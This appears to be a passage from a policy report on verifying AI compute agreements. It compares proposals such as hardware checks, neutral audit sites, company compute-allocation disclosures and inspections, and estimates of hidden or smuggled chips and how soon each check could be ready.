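
Power draw also can't show whether the use was permitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a model answering questions about sport should look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. This protects users' privacy, but it also means a cluster generating training data for a forbidden model could look exactly like one serving customers.

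## Where these checks fit in compute governance proposals

A power meter can reveal undeclared work and replay can confirm declared work, but most agreements would cover more than either can check. Proposals for governing AI compute therefore combine several methods, and they differ most in whose hardware the verifier has to trust. Three of the proposals in the table concern agreements between states. The fourth, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), concerns AI companies under their own government.

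| Proposal | Hardware the verifier relies on | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | The prover's chips in one layer, added devices in two, none in three | All four subgoals |
| Two schemes (Harack and colleagues) | The prover's chips or jointly inspected network devices, plus a neutral data centre | Whether declared computations followed the rules |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Added devices that limit and record traffic | Whether only approved models and code ran |
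| Compute reallocation (Dean and Larsen) | The company's own machines and logs | How much compute went to each purpose |

### Proposals for agreements between states

Baker and colleagues intend each of their six layers to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps that both sides have vetted, and sensors such as power meters. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

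The layers are not fully independent, because the taps and the sensors both need small trusted clusters to analyse what they record. If both used the same cluster, a flaw in it could disable two layers at once. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect a state could still get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

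In both of Harack and colleagues' schemes, the prover's data centre produces commitments to its data, code and weights as it works. One scheme uses the chips' existing trusted execution environments to produce them, and the other uses new devices on the network. The prover later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The neutral site confirms that the data match the commitments, runs the verifier's tests, and releases only the results, so both the data and the tests can stay secret. Harack and colleagues suggest running both schemes in parallel, since a flaw in the chips' security wouldn't affect the network devices.

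Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so inspectors can read code they would otherwise have to check unseen. Bandwidth caps and memory wipes restrict any program, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with 0.1 to 1 percent added to the cost of each new data centre. That is close to Cankaya's separate estimates for network taps.

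Plan A also prepares for the deal's collapse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy the chips without starting a world war. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

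### Audits under domestic law

A government can search a company's offices, punish false statements and protect employees who report them. An auditor with that backing can start from the company's own records, which would be weak evidence between rival states. Dean and Larsen propose four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, with the type of chip and the time. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. For research, it records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job.
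2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, estimates how much compute was idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which work advances capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

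In one example, work that advances capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A job that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work, which leaves less room to relabel it as safety work. Recording whether a model's answers are used for training also covers a gap in an "inference only" rule, which would otherwise let a company generate training data.

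The 30 descriptions give outsiders a modest check. The company picks them in proportion to compute, so if a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities work, the chance that at least one of the 30 is a mislabelled project is 96 percent. If the share is 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent. Outsiders would still have to recognise the problem from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version couldn't withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They worry particularly about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, both of which can happen without anyone lying outright. They argue that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than it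 reported.

An error of that size might be acceptable for a rule meant to slow a whole industry, but it would be far too large for a ban on training. In a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a month at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is six times the excess training in Shavit's example. The 6 percent is also the proposers' estimate rather than a measured error rate.

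In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to make AI safe, and would use it to set up Plan A or a stricter agreement.

### The American debate in late 2026

Other proposals for slowing AI would need similar records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law that would put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To check that a company had waited, an evaluator would need to know which model its researchers and agents used for each job.

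A log could show that, but a company could use the new model on machines missing from the log. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips has this weakness, even if it doesn't mention compute. To enforce any such limit, the verifier therefore needs an account of all the company's compute.

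Choosing between a cap on AI R&D compute and a deployment delay affects how the slowdown works more than it affects verification. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as delays or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect later.

Existing commitments are much weaker. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026).

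None of the dated commitments requires a company to account for its compute, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, the auditors could check compute disclosures as well. For now, Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later in financial reports, where a false statement would carry heavier penalties.

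### What changes between rivals

Neither the US nor China can subpoena data centres in the other country. A state can order its companies to falsify their logs, and can punish employees who talk to foreign inspectors. An international verifier therefore needs evidence from taps, replay and sensors that a domestic auditor might not need.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance on why such tools matter. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

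IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants that dialogue to lead to some constraints on both countries' AI, while the industry analyst Paul Triolo sees it as a way to manage crises.

Better verification tools wouldn't settle what the United States and China should agree to. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. I find this persuasive as a criticism of Plan A's terms but weaker as an argument against developing the tools,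 because governments could use the same tap or replay system to check very different agreements, including ones that keep research secret.

### How soon each check could be ready

The deadlines in a timed challenge are fractions of a second, but an agreement also depends on much slower steps, beginning with building and installing the equipment.

| Check | Estimated time until use |
|---|---|
| Chips off, with meters and inspectors | Available now |
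| Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Little preparation |
| Taps and other devices outside the chip | Several months at best |
| Taps on most backend networks | Several years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | 36 months to a deployable proof of concept |
| New security features inside chips | Several years |
| Fully tamper-proof enclosures | 6 to 12 years from early 2026 |

The estimate of "several months" for outside devices comes from Harack and colleagues, who wrote in July 2025 and assumed a focused effort. Seventeen months later, no complete gateway of the kind described earlier exists. Harack and colleagues expected a whole system to take longer. They considered rules on data-centre computations unverifiable at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious work.

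Testing these devices could take as long as building them, because a device that works in a friendly laboratory may fail when a state attacks it. According to Amodo, Lucid Computing now runs racks of H100 servers as a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

Until the tools are ready, data centres would have to shut down, with inspectors and satellites verifying that they stay off. David (in Somerville) says the tools would let the data centres turn back on. A government might hesitate to sign a pause that could leave its chips idle for years, but it might accept one if the tools were only a few months away.

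### Detection time and violation time

Once the equipment is running, the verifier can prevent a violation only if

detection + confirmation + response < time the violation needs to matter

Suppose daily replay exposes a hidden training run after 3 days, the parties need 3 weeks to rule out a fault, and the response takes a month. They could stop a four-month run about halfway through, but a six-week run would finish before they acted. An alarm within seconds, like those from Kimpson's power monitor, would save only about 3 days, so the six-week run would still finish first. Agreeing in advance on how to investigate a failed check would save more time than a faster sensor would.

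The right-hand side may also shrink, because better algorithms reduce the compute a run needs and a prover may already have the chips for a much larger run than the agreement allows. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses Tom Davidson's related criticism that Plan A adds a great deal of compute while keeping it away from dangerous research, and companies could quickly redirect all of it if the deal collapsed. Davidson calls this "dry tinder". The verifier would then learn of the violation immediately but still have very little time to respond, which is why Plan A includes the kill switches.

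### Could simpler means do the job?

Switching the chips off would waste roughly $140 billion a year. Cankaya's example site, with 200,000 H100s, is worth $9.3 billion, or about $46,500 per chip. At that price, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026 were worth about $700 billion, which comes to $140 billion a year if they last five years. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, so the true annual cost is probably lower, but it would still be many times the single-digit billions that Plan A allows for verification hardware.

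AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could send inspectors rather than shut down the chips. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of compute use. They could question employees and use AI agents to search the records. The article compares this with the inspections in which countries counted each other's nuclear warheads, and points out that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

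One objection is that inspectors who can read a rival's code can copy its methods. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak through published research, staff who change jobs, spies and cyberattacks. That is partly true, but occasional leaks reveal less, and more slowly, than permanent access to the repository would. A military that uses AI for its own planning is even less likely to accept such access.

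Inspectors would also read records that the prover's own systems produce. A company would struggle to keep false logs consistent with thousands of employees' messages. A state might avoid this difficulty by giving the forbidden work to a separate team, on machines that the inspected company's staff never see. Whole-lab inspection therefore seems strongest within one country, where it resembles Amodei's evaluators, and as a temporary measure between countries. According to AI Frontiers, it would allow years for developing better technical checks.

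A jointly staffed site in a neutral country would give both sides physical control, so neither could secretly alter the machines. Scale is the main difficulty. Fifteen million H100-equivalents, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling, need around 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. Few neutral countries could supply that, and the host would gain the power to seize or switch off much of the world's AI.

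Harack and colleagues avoid most of this by moving only the audits to the neutral site. Replaying a random sample needs so little compute that a few racks might be enough for a large fleet. This concentrates the secrecy problem in one building, which would hold both rivals' weights and code in readable form, at least briefly. They list securing such a site among the problems that still need research.

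Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States and China should jointly back the world's best AI lab, which would reduce each country's reason to race. Each country would still want to know that the other wasn't secretly running a better lab.

### Undeclared data centres

A secret lab could operate even if every declared site passed its checks, because the verifier can only monitor sites it has found. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. If the total were 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1 percent would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s.

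The main way to find missing chips is to count them where they are made. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they need large factories that are hard to hide. AI Frontiers proposes that auditors compare the makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites. The difference is an upper limit on how much compute could be hidden. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already suggested inspecting chip factories and tracking the location of chips automatically.

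Chips that have already been sold are poorly counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. That range is roughly 2 to 11 percent of the world's 15 million. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, but documented cases of diverted or missing chips account for only about 300,000.

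Smuggling these chips broke American law, but China could still declare them under a new agreement and let inspectors in. An amnesty for past smuggling might improve the count more than another investigation would. If China kept 660,000 of the chips hidden and connected to one another, they could complete a run of 10^27 operations, 100 times Shavit's example, in about six weeks at 40 percent of their rated speed. If inspectors took a year to find the site, China could finish eight such runs there.

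Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader puts the plan's median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and someone replies that this figure does not allow for detection. That amount is a small share only because the plan expects the world's total to be very large by then.

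A fixed hidden stock of chips matters less if declared compute keeps growing. If the total doubled every year, a stock that is 4.4 percent of it today would be about 0.5 percent in three years. The same growth adds to Davidson's dry tinder, so a negotiator has to decide whether hidden sites or a sudden collapse of the deal is the greater danger. Hidden chips would matter more under an agreement that stopped all frontier development, because the declared sites would no longer be moving ahead of them.

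Intelligence agencies can look for the sites directly. A site with 150,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 200 megawatts and produce as much heat, which satellites might detect, though a private power station could keep it off the grid's records. The site also needs builders, technicians and researchers. Suppose 500 people know about it and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling someone. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is 92 percent, or 22 percent if only 50 people know. The real chance could be much lower, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

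Chip tracking can leave out ordinary phones and computers for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on these devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply, too many for a government to use in secret. Plan A warns that tracking could have to include them if their production grows enough.
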